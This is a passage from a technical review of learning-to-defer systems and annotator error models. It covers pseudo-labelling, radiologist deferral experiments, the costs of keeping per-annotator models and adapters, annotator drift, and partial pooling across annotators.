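Suppose an annotator in a ten-class task labels 30 of every 100 wolves "husky" and makes no other mistakes. Even if the predictor identifies those 30 wolves perfectly, step 3 spreads their pseudo-labels evenly over the nine wrong classes.

| Label given to 100 wolves | Annotator | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 70 | 70 |
| Husky | 30 | about 3 |
| Each of the other eight classes | 0 | about 3 |

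This harms a system that combines the classifier's answer with the annotator's, but not one that only chooses between them, for which all wrong answers are equally bad. Suppose the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being a wolf and a 20% chance of being a husky, and the annotator says "husky". With the annotator's real error rates, the products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for wolf and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for husky, so the probability of a wolf is 55%. With the error rates in the pseudo-labels, the product for wolf falls to 0.8 × 0.033 = 0.027 and the probability to 12%. The system would then answer "husky", which would be wrong 55% of the time.

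Combining a real annotator's answer with a classifier's can improve accuracy. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, tested a system that can either combine the two answers or defer to the person. On microscope images in three classes, labelled by eight people, its accuracy averaged over different workloads was 85.3%, compared with 84.1% when it could only defer. In their simulation with photographs, annotators confused classes from the same group of similar classes, which is closer to the wolf example than to choosing a wrong class at random.

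The loss is greater when the answer is a number. A person who always overestimates ages by ten years is wrong every time, but subtracting ten would correct every answer. Standard deferral systems use the annotator's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) instead studies how to learn a correction to it, which requires knowing how the person errs as well as when.

Step 3 also discards the predictor's uncertainty by keeping only the more probable outcome. An image that the annotator has a 99% chance of labelling correctly and one with an 80% chance both become "right". A deferral system trained on these pseudo-labels would treat the annotator as perfect on both, although a classifier with 90% confidence in its own label should defer only the first. Drawing each pseudo-label at random with the predicted probability would preserve the difference on average. *Probabilistic Learning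 to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) presents another method, for several annotators at once. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), that method handles missing labels with expectation-maximization, the alternating procedure behind Dawid and Skene's method, which can use the probabilities of the missing labels.

### Simulated annotators

Hemmer and colleagues first tested their method on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 subclasses, grouped into 20 larger classes. The task was to name the larger class. They simulated two annotators, one always right on 60 of the subclasses and the other on 90. They chose these subclasses by picking one at random and then favouring others that looked similar to it. On the remaining subclasses, each annotator guessed, with a preference for subclasses similar to the true one. This design made the mistakes depend on the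 content of the image, which suits the method.

They scored the predictor with F0.5, which combines two shares. *Precision* (P) is the share of the items marked "right" that the annotator really does get right. *Recall* (R) is the share of the items the annotator gets right that the predictor marks "right". The formula, which gives more weight to precision, is

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R).

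This score can be high even when the predictor has learned nothing about individual items. If the annotator's accuracy is p, a predictor that always answers "right" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so it scores 1.25p/(0.25p + 1). For an annotator who is right on 900 of 1,000 items, that is 0.918, although the predictor finds none of the 100 mistakes. A predictor that found 50 of the mistakes and raised 50 false alarms would score only 0.944, so a small difference near the top of the scale can reflect a large difference in how many mistakes are found.

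The table compares the FixMatch version with a standard classifier (a support vector machine) that used the same representation but only the annotator's labels. The last row is a minimum, because the simulated annotators sometimes guessed correctly.

| Annotator's labels | Strong on 60: labels only | Strong on 60: with FixMatch | Strong on 90: labels only | Strong on 90: with FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
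| 40 | 0.745 | 0.797 | 0.921 | 0.924 |
| 120 | 0.816 | 0.841 | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| 400 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| 5,000 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Always "right" | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

For the weaker annotator, the predictor had clearly learned something from 40 labels. Always answering "right" would match its score of 0.797 only if the annotator were right 76% of the time, which would require correct guesses on about 40% of the images in the weak subclasses. For the stronger annotator, the score with 40 labels was 0.924, which doesn't show that the predictor had learned anything, because always answering "right" would score the same if just 7% of the annotator's guesses on weak-subclass images were correct. With 120 labels, the score was well above that level. FixMatch helped most when labels were scarce, and with 5,000 labels the simpler classifier did as well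 or better.

Hemmer and colleagues then used the pseudo-labels to train three existing deferral systems. With six of the annotator's labels per class, or 120 in all, the system that treats "defer" as an extra class was about 99% as accurate as when it had the annotator's label for every training image. All three systems beat both the annotator alone and the classifier alone.

### A real radiologist

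The second experiment used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Three radiologists had labelled each image, and a panel had decided the correct label. Hemmer and colleagues chose the radiologist with the most labels, whose ID ends in 357, and the two-class task of deciding whether an image shows *airspace opacity*, a cloudy area in the lung. They had 2,350 images and set aside those from a fifth of the patients for testing.

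With six labels per class, here only 12 in total, one deferral system reached 99.1% of the accuracy it had with full labels, and the other two reached 98.8%. All three again beat both the radiologist and the classifier. This suggests that a hospital can start using a deferral system after a radiologist has labelled a dozen old scans.

A system can beat both the radiologist and the classifier by using only the radiologist's overall accuracy, so beating both doesn't show that the method predicted which images the radiologist would get wrong. Suppose a radiologist is right 90% of the time on every kind of scan, while a classifier is right on 98% of one half of the scans and 70% of the other half, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each half. The classifier alone is right 84% of the time. A system that uses the classifier's answer when the classifier is more than 90% sure, and the radiologist's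 answer otherwise, is right 94% of the time.

Reaching 99% of the full-label accuracy may not be difficult on these images either. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) used full labels from the same dataset to train systems that divide images between a classifier and two radiologists. Sending every image to the better radiologist would have achieved between 98.3% and 99.9% of those systems' accuracy. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the later experiment had only one radiologist, but they show that a system can have little room to improve on a good radiologist.

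The predictor's own scores, shown in the next table, are a more direct test. The table compares the FixMatch version with a small neural network that used the same representation but only the radiologist's labels. The last column gives the accuracy the radiologist would need for a baseline that always predicts "right" to equal the FixMatch score.

| Radiologist's labels | Labels only | With FixMatch | Accuracy at which "always right" ties |
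|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.859 | 0.907 | 88.7% |
| 8 | 0.886 | 0.923 | 90.5% |
| 12 | 0.890 | 0.926 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 89.8% |
| 40 | 0.914 | 0.927 | 91.0% |
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.922 | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.923 | 0.920 | 90.1% |

The FixMatch score hardly changes between 8 and 500 labels, and its standard deviation across the five runs at each size is 0.002 or less. We would expect this from a predictor that answers "right" for nearly every item. Without FixMatch, the score rises to the same level as labels are added and then stops rising, which would also happen if more labels simply made the network answer "right" more often.

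Whether "always right" explains the scores depends on the radiologist's accuracy, which Hemmer and colleagues don't state. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* provides enough data to partly calculate it, because the same radiologist, 357, appears in two pairs. For each pair, it gives the accuracy of the better radiologist and the accuracy of choosing between the two at random, which is close to their average. On the images 357 shared with radiologist 117, the better one scored 95.3% and the random choice 89.5%, so the other scored about 83.7%. A breakdown of the results shows that the lower score is 357's. On the images 357 shared with radiologist 121, the two radiologists scored 91.0% and about 87.1%, but the results don't show which score is 357's.

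| Accuracy of radiologist 357 | Score of "always right" |
|---|---|
| 83.7% (images shared with 117) | 0.865 |
| 87.1% (shared with 121, if 357 was the worse) | 0.894 |
| 91.0% (shared with 121, if 357 was the better) | 0.927 |

If the radiologist was right on 84% to 87% of the test images, the predictor's score of about 0.92 was a real improvement on always predicting "right". If the figure was 90% or 91%, this score shows no benefit from the predictor. The pairs had more than 800 images in common, so for an overall accuracy of 90.5%, the radiologist must have been right on at least 94% of the images not shared with 117. That is possible, but well above either figure for the images shared with 121.

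Zhang and colleagues used the same X-rays and reported accuracies of about 89%, 94% and 80% for three "experts", but these figures don't settle the question. No radiologist labelled the whole collection, so each "expert" must combine several people's labels. According to the paper's 2024 version, testing also used the majority vote of the three "experts" as the correct label, not the panel's decision.

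The differences between scores are further evidence that the predictor did not always answer "right". If it had, its score on a fixed set of test images would have been the same however many labels it had learned from, but the scores differ by up to 0.01 between 8 and 500 labels. At least some of its answers must have changed, unless the test images did. The published scores are therefore compatible with a predictor that found some of this radiologist's mistakes and with one that found almost none. The share of mistakes it caught would distinguish between the two.

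*Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* provides better evidence that the radiologist's mistakes depend on the image. A system that had learned from hundreds of labelled images divided the work between radiologists 357 and 117 and a classifier. Radiologist 357 was right on 98.8% of the images assigned to 357, but on only 79.9% of those assigned to 117. Radiologist 357 may rarely make mistakes on clear lungs, and the system may have assigned them mostly clear lungs. In that case, a confusion matrix would capture much of the difference.

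Even a predictor that had learned this pattern perfectly could score the same as "always right", because the radiologist is more likely to be right than wrong in both groups. The useful information is the difference between 80% and 99%, which the score doesn't measure and step 3 discards.

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether pseudo-labels made the deferral systems less fair to some patients. Compared with full labels, the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank by 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points in two systems and grew by 0.3 in the third. They found no evidence that pseudo-labels systematically increase bias, although differences in accuracy between age groups grew in all three systems, by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

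### Choosing which items to label

Hemmer and colleagues chose the annotator's items at random, with equal numbers from each class, and suggest that choosing them more carefully could improve the method. A random scan often reveals little about the annotator. If we already know that Ben is reliable on fatty tissue, another fatty scan tells us almost nothing new, while a scan of medium density could show where he starts to make mistakes.

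Suppose we measure density from 0 to 100, and Ben catches every tumour below some limit and misses every tumour above it. We first show him a tumour at density 50. If he catches it, the limit is higher and the next one should be at 75. If he misses it, the next should be at 25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow it to less than one point. With randomly chosen tumours, locating the limit that precisely would take about a hundred answers.

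Charusaie and colleagues generalize this idea in an algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements:

1. List candidate rules for when the annotator's label will differ from the correct one.
2. Find the items on which the remaining rules give different predictions, and ask the annotator to label a random selection of them.
3. Discard every rule that made a wrong prediction, then return to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, use a remaining rule to mark many more items right or wrong, and train the classifier and the deferral decision on them.

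They prove that when the algorithm chooses the items, the number of labels needed from the annotator grows roughly with log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate the finished system may have. For randomly chosen items, the number in their result grows with (1/ε²) · log(1/ε), and 1/ε² is 10,000 at an error rate of 1%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing items, because the proof for the algorithm also assumes that one candidate rule predicts the annotator's mistakes perfectly. Under the same assumption, random selection in Ben's example needs about a hundred labels, not thousands.

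The assumption that one rule is perfect is a serious limitation with real people. If Ben has a 10% chance of an unrelated slip on each scan, he has a 52% chance of making at least one in seven scans. A single slip makes the algorithm permanently discard the correct rule. Asking about several similar scans before discarding a rule would help, but would cancel part of the method's reduction in questions. Charusaie and colleagues believe they can extend the method to cases where no rule is perfect.

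They tested the algorithm on a simulated annotator. Each item was a number between 0 and 1, the annotator was always wrong above 0.3 and always right below it, and the candidate rules were 100 possible cut-offs. Averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets, the algorithm reached a similar error with fewer of the annotator's labels than training on randomly chosen items. A radiologist's mistakes are unlikely to follow a single cut-off, and a longer list of candidate rules takes more labels to narrow down.

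## What it costs to keep one model per annotator

A hospital could fit and keep a separate confusion matrix or error predictor for each of its radiologists. Ramgolam and colleagues call this impractical for a large group because M annotators need M models, the models are expensive to run, and nothing learned about one person improves the predictions for another. They don't measure these drawbacks. The last one lowers accuracy or raises the number of labels each person must supply. We can estimate the other two from published figures.

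### Labels and checking

Suppose 100 annotators work on a ten-class task. If each labels 20 items, the total is 2,000 labels. A deferral system that needs every annotator's label for each of 50,000 training items would require 5 million.

Two annotation projects illustrate how long annotation can take. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets, eventually taking about nine seconds per tweet. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people answered several questions about each dialogue, taking almost six minutes per dialogue.

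| Task | Time per item | 100 people, 20 items each | 100 people, 50,000 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 9 seconds | 5 hours | 12,500 hours |
| Dialogues | 5.9 minutes | 195 hours | 488,000 hours |

This saving comes from asking each person for fewer labels, not from sharing a model. Hemmer and colleagues' method also works from a handful of labels, even though it fits a separate predictor to each person.

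A panel also has to establish the correct answers, which means 20 answers if all 100 people label the same 20 items, but 2,000 if everyone gets different items. Using the same items for everyone doesn't hurt separate models, because each one learns from only one person's labels. A shared model could learn more from 2,000 different items, since it can combine different people's labels to learn which items are difficult.

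Checking a model can take more labels than fitting it. Suppose a model predicts a person's labels correctly 80% of the time. Measuring that figure to within about eight percentage points takes 100 labels that were not used to fit the model. For 100 people, that is 10,000 labels, five times as many as were used to fit the models.

A smaller check holds back 20 labels per person and averages the results over everyone. The average is accurate to within about two points, but it can hide individuals whose labels the system predicts badly. Both checks work equally well for separate models and for a shared one. The hospital needs the larger check only if it wants to vouch for the predictions about each person.

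Real datasets often have too few labels for either check. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) used tweets that 819 people had labelled by whether the content offended them, with an average of 14 labels per person. Setting labels aside for tuning and testing left only about seven per person for training.

### Computing and storage

Tailor and colleagues measured the size and speed of four deferral systems on small photographs in 20 classes. The first was fitted to the average annotator. The second adjusted the first to each annotator by *fine-tuning*, or training briefly on that person's context set. The other two used a *context encoder*, a network that turns the context set into a summary of the annotator without further training.

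| System | Parameters (millions) | Training, one pass through the data | Prediction for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 11.70 | 40 s | 10 s |
| Fine-tuned to each annotator | 11.70 | 40 s | 248 s |
| Context encoder | 11.93 | 149 s | 15 s |
| Context encoder with attention | 12.06 | 163 s | 15 s |

A full system fitted to one person would be about as large as the one for the average annotator. A hundred of these systems would have 1.17 billion parameters, almost 100 times as many as the 12.1 million in one shared model with attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the most relevant examples. At four bytes per parameter, the hundred systems would still take up only 4.7 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

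The difference in training time matters more. Tailor and colleagues trained for 100 passes, so each separate system would take about 67 minutes on their graphics processor, and 100 systems would take about 112 hours. The shared model with attention took about four and a half hours, about as long as four separate systems, but it learned from only ten simulated annotators, and training on 100 could take longer.

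The prediction times appear to show that personal adjustment is slow, since fine-tuning took 248 seconds and the context encoders about 15. But the test simulated a new annotator for every batch of eight images. The 5,000 images made 625 batches, so the system adapted 625 times. Compared with the 10 seconds that prediction takes without any adaptation, the extra cost of fine-tuning is

(248.4 − 9.8) / 625 ≈ 0.38 seconds per annotator.

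A hospital whose radiologists stay for years would adapt the model once per person and save the result. Adapting to 100 people would take 38 seconds, and each later prediction would be as fast as with the average system. The 38 seconds includes five training steps but excludes the search for good settings. Searching ten combinations would take only a few seconds per person.

Fine-tuning is this fast because it changes only the final layers. The rest of the network stays the same for everyone, so the hospital needs only one copy of it. In this experiment, Tailor and colleagues used one network to classify images and another of the same design to decide when to defer. Only the second has to depend on the annotator, so keeping a full system for each person would duplicate the classifier unnecessarily.

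A personal part can be smaller still. If the common network represents an image with 256 numbers, a single output layer that predicts which of ten labels a person will give needs 257 numbers per label, or 2,570 in total. A confusion matrix needs 90. For 100 annotators, the output layers would take up about one megabyte and the matrices 36 kilobytes.

### Personal adapters for language models

Language models are often much larger, so keeping a full copy for each person requires many more parameters. *Adapters* remove the need for full copies. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed. Ignatev and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a language model with 125 million parameters to individual annotators. The third uses a *hypernetwork*, a shared network that generates an adapter for each person. The table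 gives the number of parameters each approach trains.

| Annotators in the dataset | Full model each | Adapter each | One hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 750 million | 4 million | 5.3 million |
| 74 | 9.3 billion | 49 million | 5.4 million |
| 334 | 42 billion | 220 million | 5.6 million |
| 819 | 102 billion | 541 million | 5.9 million |

Separate adapters need fewer parameters than the hypernetwork for up to eight people. At four bytes per parameter, the 819 adapters needed for the largest group would take up 2.2 gigabytes, which makes it hard to accept Ignatev and colleagues' claim that separate adapters are infeasible for that group. The hypernetwork ran at about a sixteenth of the speed of an ordinary classifier because it has to generate the weights before it can use them. A system could generate each adapter once and save it, but storage would then grow with the number of people,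 as it does with separate adapters.

The part of a model stored separately for each person can be very small. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared private adapters of 4.19 million parameters each with a design that stores eight numbers per user and shares everything else. Because the shared parts are large, this design saves space only with 17 or more users. At 1,024 users, it takes up 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for the private adapters.

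Sui and colleagues also examined how much private adapters have in common. The 32 directions that best described the changes in one group of users' adapters, under 1% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for randomly chosen directions. Some of this overlap arises because all the adapters learn the same task. When they trained adapters on random mixtures of users' data, the directions still captured much of the change, though 14 to 21 percentage points less than with real users. Separate adapters therefore store a lot of the same information. The study covered people's preferences and writing, not their labelling errors, which may overlap more or less.

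Running many different adapters at once also slows text generation. A server can push many users' requests through the shared model in one large multiplication, but it can't merge their different adapters into that multiplication (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review). In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 256 simultaneous requests to a model with three billion parameters. Each step of generating text took 21.9 milliseconds when the requests used 8 different adapters and 48.8 milliseconds when they used 128.

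Part of this delay is avoidable. For each adapter, the standard software reserves enough work for all 256 requests, even if only ten use that adapter. Li and colleagues reserved only as much as the busiest adapter needed, which cut the time spent on 128 adapters by 28%. Even without this change, the server handled 256 requests per step at about 0.2 milliseconds each, so the delay would hardly matter for a system that predicts the labels of 100 people.

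Adapters for very large models can take up a lot of storage. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a case where each adapter takes 2 gigabytes, so 500 take 1 terabyte. It also reports that cloud providers already run hundreds of adapters on their servers, so keeping one model per annotator is an established practice at that scale.

### New staff and departures

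A new radiologist hasn't labelled anything yet, so there is no data to train a per-annotator model on. Tailor and colleagues point out that a hospital using a conventional deferral system has to train a new one whenever a doctor joins. With small personal parts, the hospital can start from the average annotator and adjust the predictions as labels arrive. If 30 of 100 annotators are replaced in a year, collecting 20 labels from each new person means 600 labels, which take an hour and a half at nine seconds each.

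A shared model doesn't remove this problem. When Tailor and colleagues gave their context encoder no examples of an annotator's work, the system handled nearly 99% of the items itself. This is cautious, but it could become permanent, because a system that never passes items to the new radiologist never collects the answers that would show how accurate the radiologist is. Whichever design the hospital uses, someone has to give the new radiologist a set of items with known answers.

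Tailor and colleagues suggest that doctors do a few warm-up diagnoses on old cases before a shift, which would also keep the context set recent. If 100 annotators each work 220 shifts a year, 20 warm-up labels per shift add up to 440,000 labels a year. The hospital therefore needs to know how quickly people's error patterns change.

### How much annotators change

The evidence suggests that most people are fairly stable and a few change a lot. In 2016, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* reported that the accuracy of long-term crowdworkers fell by an average of 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. These workers may have stopped or taken breaks when they were tired, which a radiologist in the middle of a shift may not be able to do.

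Mou and colleagues looked for changes within a single session. Of 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small photographs, 18 (0.7%) lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first half and the second. Some of these drops could be due to chance, especially among weak annotators, but others followed a clear pattern. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short period and then recovered.

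For three of the 18 people, Mou and colleagues compared an ordinary deferral system with one that accounted for time and the person's recent results. In simulations based on those people's accuracy, the second system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate. The gains were similar on their real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. These gains are close to the largest that tracking such changes could produce in that dataset, because the researchers chose people whose accuracy changed unusually sharply.

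Drift among radiologists may matter little for deferral. Mou and colleagues based their pattern of drift on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The gap between the trainees' preliminary reports and the final versions grew as the day went on and narrowed somewhat after lunch. When Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect when the system should defer. They had to exaggerate the drift to tell the methods apart, and they call the resulting experiment a stress test.

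Change over weeks can be larger. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' project, agreement among the three students fell from 92 to 60 over seven batches, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention. Neither the length of the tweets nor the students' speed explained the fall.

Another possible explanation is the timing of their work. Agreement was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart, and the gaps grew longer in later batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines spread the work out. Students working at the same time may also have discussed the tweets, which would have made the early agreement too high. Agreement scores alone can't show which explanation is right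 or which student changed.

Some drift comes from learning. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators labelled social influence techniques in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, then in the original 30 again. On average, they kept about 65% of their original labels for each technique. The changes were partly systematic, as they used "Liking" 25% less often and "Labeling" 46% more often, apparently because they had learned to tell similar techniques apart. Language models trained on the later labels did slightly better, so the change may have been an improvement. But a personal model trained on the first round would have been out of date within weeks.

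A person's labelling can also change from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether phrases in research papers were annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a check at the end of the first day would not have revealed a problem.

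If a person tires in the same way every day, the model can use the time of day as an input and needs no refitting. In Mou and colleagues' simulations, a system that had learned each person's usual pattern lost at most 0.36 points without feedback on their recent answers. A lasting change, such as a new understanding of the categories, requires new labels.

Detecting a lasting change in an annotator's accuracy takes many labels. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs roughly 70 labels on items with known answers to have about an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Checking 100 annotators once therefore takes 7,000 labels, more than three times the 2,000 that the models first learned from, and would produce about five false alarms if nobody had changed. A shared model needs these checks too, because the hospital can't tell from other people's labels that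 one person has become careless.

### Changes that affect everyone

When an organization changes its labelling guidelines, every personal model may become outdated at once. If a hospital tells its 100 radiologists to mark smaller spots as suspicious, each person's confusion matrix will understate how often they mark a spot as suspicious. With separate models, the hospital has to collect new labels from all 100 people. A shared model might estimate the change from only some people's labels, if everyone responds to the new rule in a similar way.

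If the hospital replaces the common network, it has to refit every personal output layer. Ben's layer, for example, may have learned that his mistakes go with a high value of the twelfth number in an image's representation, and in a new network that number will mean something else. The hospital doesn't need new labels if it has kept the old ones and the images. Refitting takes only 0.4 seconds of computing per person, but someone still has to check the results. Confusion matrices avoid this problem because they don't use the representation.

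A shared model also needs retraining when its common network changes, and any retraining can alter its predictions for everyone. Adding one unusual annotator to the training data might improve predictions on average but worsen them for several other people, so a careful hospital would repeat its checks for all 100 people.

### What separate models make easier

With separate models, one person's data can distort only the predictions about that person. Several of the annotators that Mou and colleagues examined were close to chance accuracy for most of a session. In a shared model, labels from annotators like these help set the parameters used for everyone.

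Separate models are also easy to delete. If a radiologist leaves and asks the hospital to remove their data, it can delete their labels and confusion matrix, and nothing derived from them remains. If their labels helped train a shared model, deleting their personal summary doesn't remove their influence on the common parameters. Removing that influence reliably requires retraining without their labels. Separate models have less of an advantage when they use a prior that comes from everyone's labels. A shared model that only takes a person's context set as input, without training on it, makes their data as easy to remove as a separate model does.

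Small personal models are easier to audit too. A radiologist can see in their own confusion matrix an estimate that they miss 40% of tumours, and ask for the scans behind that figure. Designs with a small personal part offer some of this benefit, although eight numbers inside a language model are harder to interpret than a table of error rates. Sui and colleagues suggest that separating the shared and individual parts could help with targeted auditing.

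Any record of a person's mistakes carries a risk for that person. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor workers, and recommend using them only to decide when to defer. A readable table helps a radiologist correct an unfair estimate, but it also makes it easier for a manager to rank the staff.

### Which costs grow with the number of annotators

The next table compares a full separate model for each annotator, a common network with a small part for each annotator, and one shared model that takes a context set as input. Tailor and colleagues measured the times and sizes.

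| Cost | Full model each | Small personal part each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting, individual checks and drift | grows | grows | grows |
| Training | 67 minutes per person | under a second per person | 4.5 hours in their test, none for a new person |
| Storage | 47 megabytes per person | about 10 kilobytes for a ten-class output layer | one model, plus each person's examples |
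| New common network | not applicable | refit every personal part | retrain the model once |
| Removing a person's data | delete one model | delete one personal part | retrain if their labels trained it |

Ramgolam and colleagues' objection is strongest against full separate models, because each person adds more than an hour of training time. It is weak against small personal parts, which need almost no compute or storage. The time people spend labelling and checking remains a large burden, and it grows with the number of annotators under every design. A shared model can reduce that time only if other people's labels can replace some of those each person would otherwise supply.

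## Sharing data among annotators the model already knows

Other people's labels can stand in for some of a person's own because annotators who do the same job tend to resemble each other. Suppose the radiologists at a hospital are right 80% of the time on average, and one of them gets only four of eight test scans right. That radiologist may have had bad luck, so 50% is probably too low an estimate. *Partial pooling* estimates each person's accuracy as a compromise between their own record and the group's average:

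estimate = (n × own accuracy + s × group mean) / (n + s).

Here n is the number of test items the person has labelled, and s is the number of labels the group's average counts as. This is the same calculation as with the imaginary counts of a Beta prior, except that the counts come from other annotators' results. With a group mean of 0.80 and s = 10, the estimate for a person with a raw score of 50% depends on how many labels that score is based on.

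| Record | Own accuracy | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 right | 0.50 | (4 + 8) / 18 = 0.67 |
| 40 of 80 right | 0.50 | (40 + 8) / 90 = 0.53 |

The value of s depends on how alike the annotators are. If their true accuracies follow a Beta distribution with mean μ and variance v, then s = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1. The next table applies this formula to a group with a mean accuracy of 0.80.

| Standard deviation between people | s | Estimate after 4 of 8 right |
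|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 0.77 |
| 12 points | 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 points | 3 | 0.58 |

Herde and colleagues had 20 people label lookalike animals. The mean was 65.6% and the standard deviation was 14.7 points, which gives an s of about 9. After 20 labels, a person's own record would get more than two thirds of the weight. Estimating a confusion matrix relies more on the group's data, because the formula applies to each row separately. With 20 labels spread over ten classes and s = 10, the two labels in each row get only a sixth of the weight.

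### Who gains from pooling

Like a strong prior, pooling steadies most estimates but pulls those for unusual people towards the average. The table shows the typical error of an estimate from eight labels, again with a group mean of 0.80 and s = 10.

| True accuracy | Own labels only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.29 |

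Pooling helps anyone whose true accuracy is between about 52% and 94%. If accuracies in the group follow the Beta distribution that s = 10 implies, about 87% of people are in that range. Most of the rest are excellent annotators, whose accuracy the formula slightly underestimates. The serious errors occur for the few very weak annotators. Someone who is right 30% of the time gets an average estimate of 58%, and in a two-class task the hospital would then trust labels that it should reverse. More labels from that person reduce the problem. With 80 labels, the typical error is 0.07 with pooling and 0.05 without.

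Xu and Jurgens sort models of annotators by how much they pool data across annotators. An unpooled model treats every annotator independently, a fully pooled one treats them all as the same person, and partial pooling covers everything in between. They report that a 2018 comparison by Paun and colleagues found that partial pooling best balanced flexibility and reliable generalization. They also conclude that the most successful methods in their survey use partial pooling, but most of the surveyed methods do, so there are few unpooled ones to compare them with.

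### One common error table

Partial pooling gives every item the same mixture of personal and group behaviour. But a radiologist might make the mistakes everyone makes on blurred scans and mistakes of their own on clear scans. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* builds on this idea and suggests that people fall back on common sense when they are unsure and use their own expertise when they are confident. In its datasets of photographs and music clips, 61% of annotators labelled a street as "inside city" and 63.6% labelled metal as rock, respectively.

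Its method, CoNAL, gives each annotator a personal confusion matrix and adds one common matrix for everybody. The predicted label is a mixture of the two:

P(m | x, e) = w · P(m | x, common matrix) + (1 − w) · P(m | x, e's own matrix).

The weight w depends on both the item and the annotator. A small network turns each into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a weight between 0 and 1. The annotator's list, called an *annotator embedding*, is a short description of the person, learned during training.

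Suppose the common matrix gives a 40% chance that a wolf is labelled "husky", while one annotator's own matrix gives 5%. For a blurred photograph with w = 0.7, the predicted chance that this annotator calls a wolf a husky is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 29.5%. For a sharp one with w = 0.3, it is 15.5%. The method normalizes both lists before multiplying them. If that means scaling them to length 1, as is usual, w can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so these two weights are close to the extremes.

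CoNAL learns the classifier, the matrices and the weights together from the annotators' labels, without ground truth. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on new items.

| Treatment of annotators | Photographs | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matrices only | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Similar annotators share a matrix | 82.7% | 75.8% |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 85.3% | 81.9% |
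| Common matrix plus personal ones (CoNAL) | 87.1% | 84.1% |

The method in the second row also merged the labels of each item before training its classifier, which discards information, so its low scores don't prove that grouping people is a bad idea. In simulations where annotators had no mistakes in common, CoNAL did about as well as the other methods, so the common matrix did little harm there.

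All these figures measure how well the classifier finds the correct label. CoNAL has a weakness in predicting a particular annotator, which they don't measure. Partial pooling moves the estimate for a person with few labels towards the group's, but CoNAL's training penalty pushes the personal matrices away from the common one. The penalty helps separate shared mistakes from individual ones, and it raised accuracy by one to two points. But an annotator with 20 labels still needs a whole personal matrix, which always has some influence on the prediction. The paper mentions an older alternative, by Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz in 2015, which replaces a person's matrix with the common one when they have few labels.

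### Groups of similar annotators

A single group average can also mislead when there are distinct kinds of annotator. Suppose three quarters of a team are right 90% of the time and the rest are right 50% of the time. The mean is 80%, but no annotator has that accuracy. An annotator who gets four of eight items right has a 95% probability of being in the weaker group, so their expected accuracy is 52%. Partial pooling with s = 10 would give 67%. Knowing that there are two groups makes the eight labels much more informative.

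Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, form such groups from the labels alone, without demographic information. Their method works as follows:

1. For every pair of annotators, find the items that both labelled and measure how far they agree beyond chance.
2. Convert agreement into distance, so that people who often agree are close together.
3. Divide the annotators into a few clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points. The number of clusters is usually the smallest number of labels that any item has, which here meant three or five.
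4. Merge the labels within each cluster by majority vote, and train a model to predict each cluster's label.

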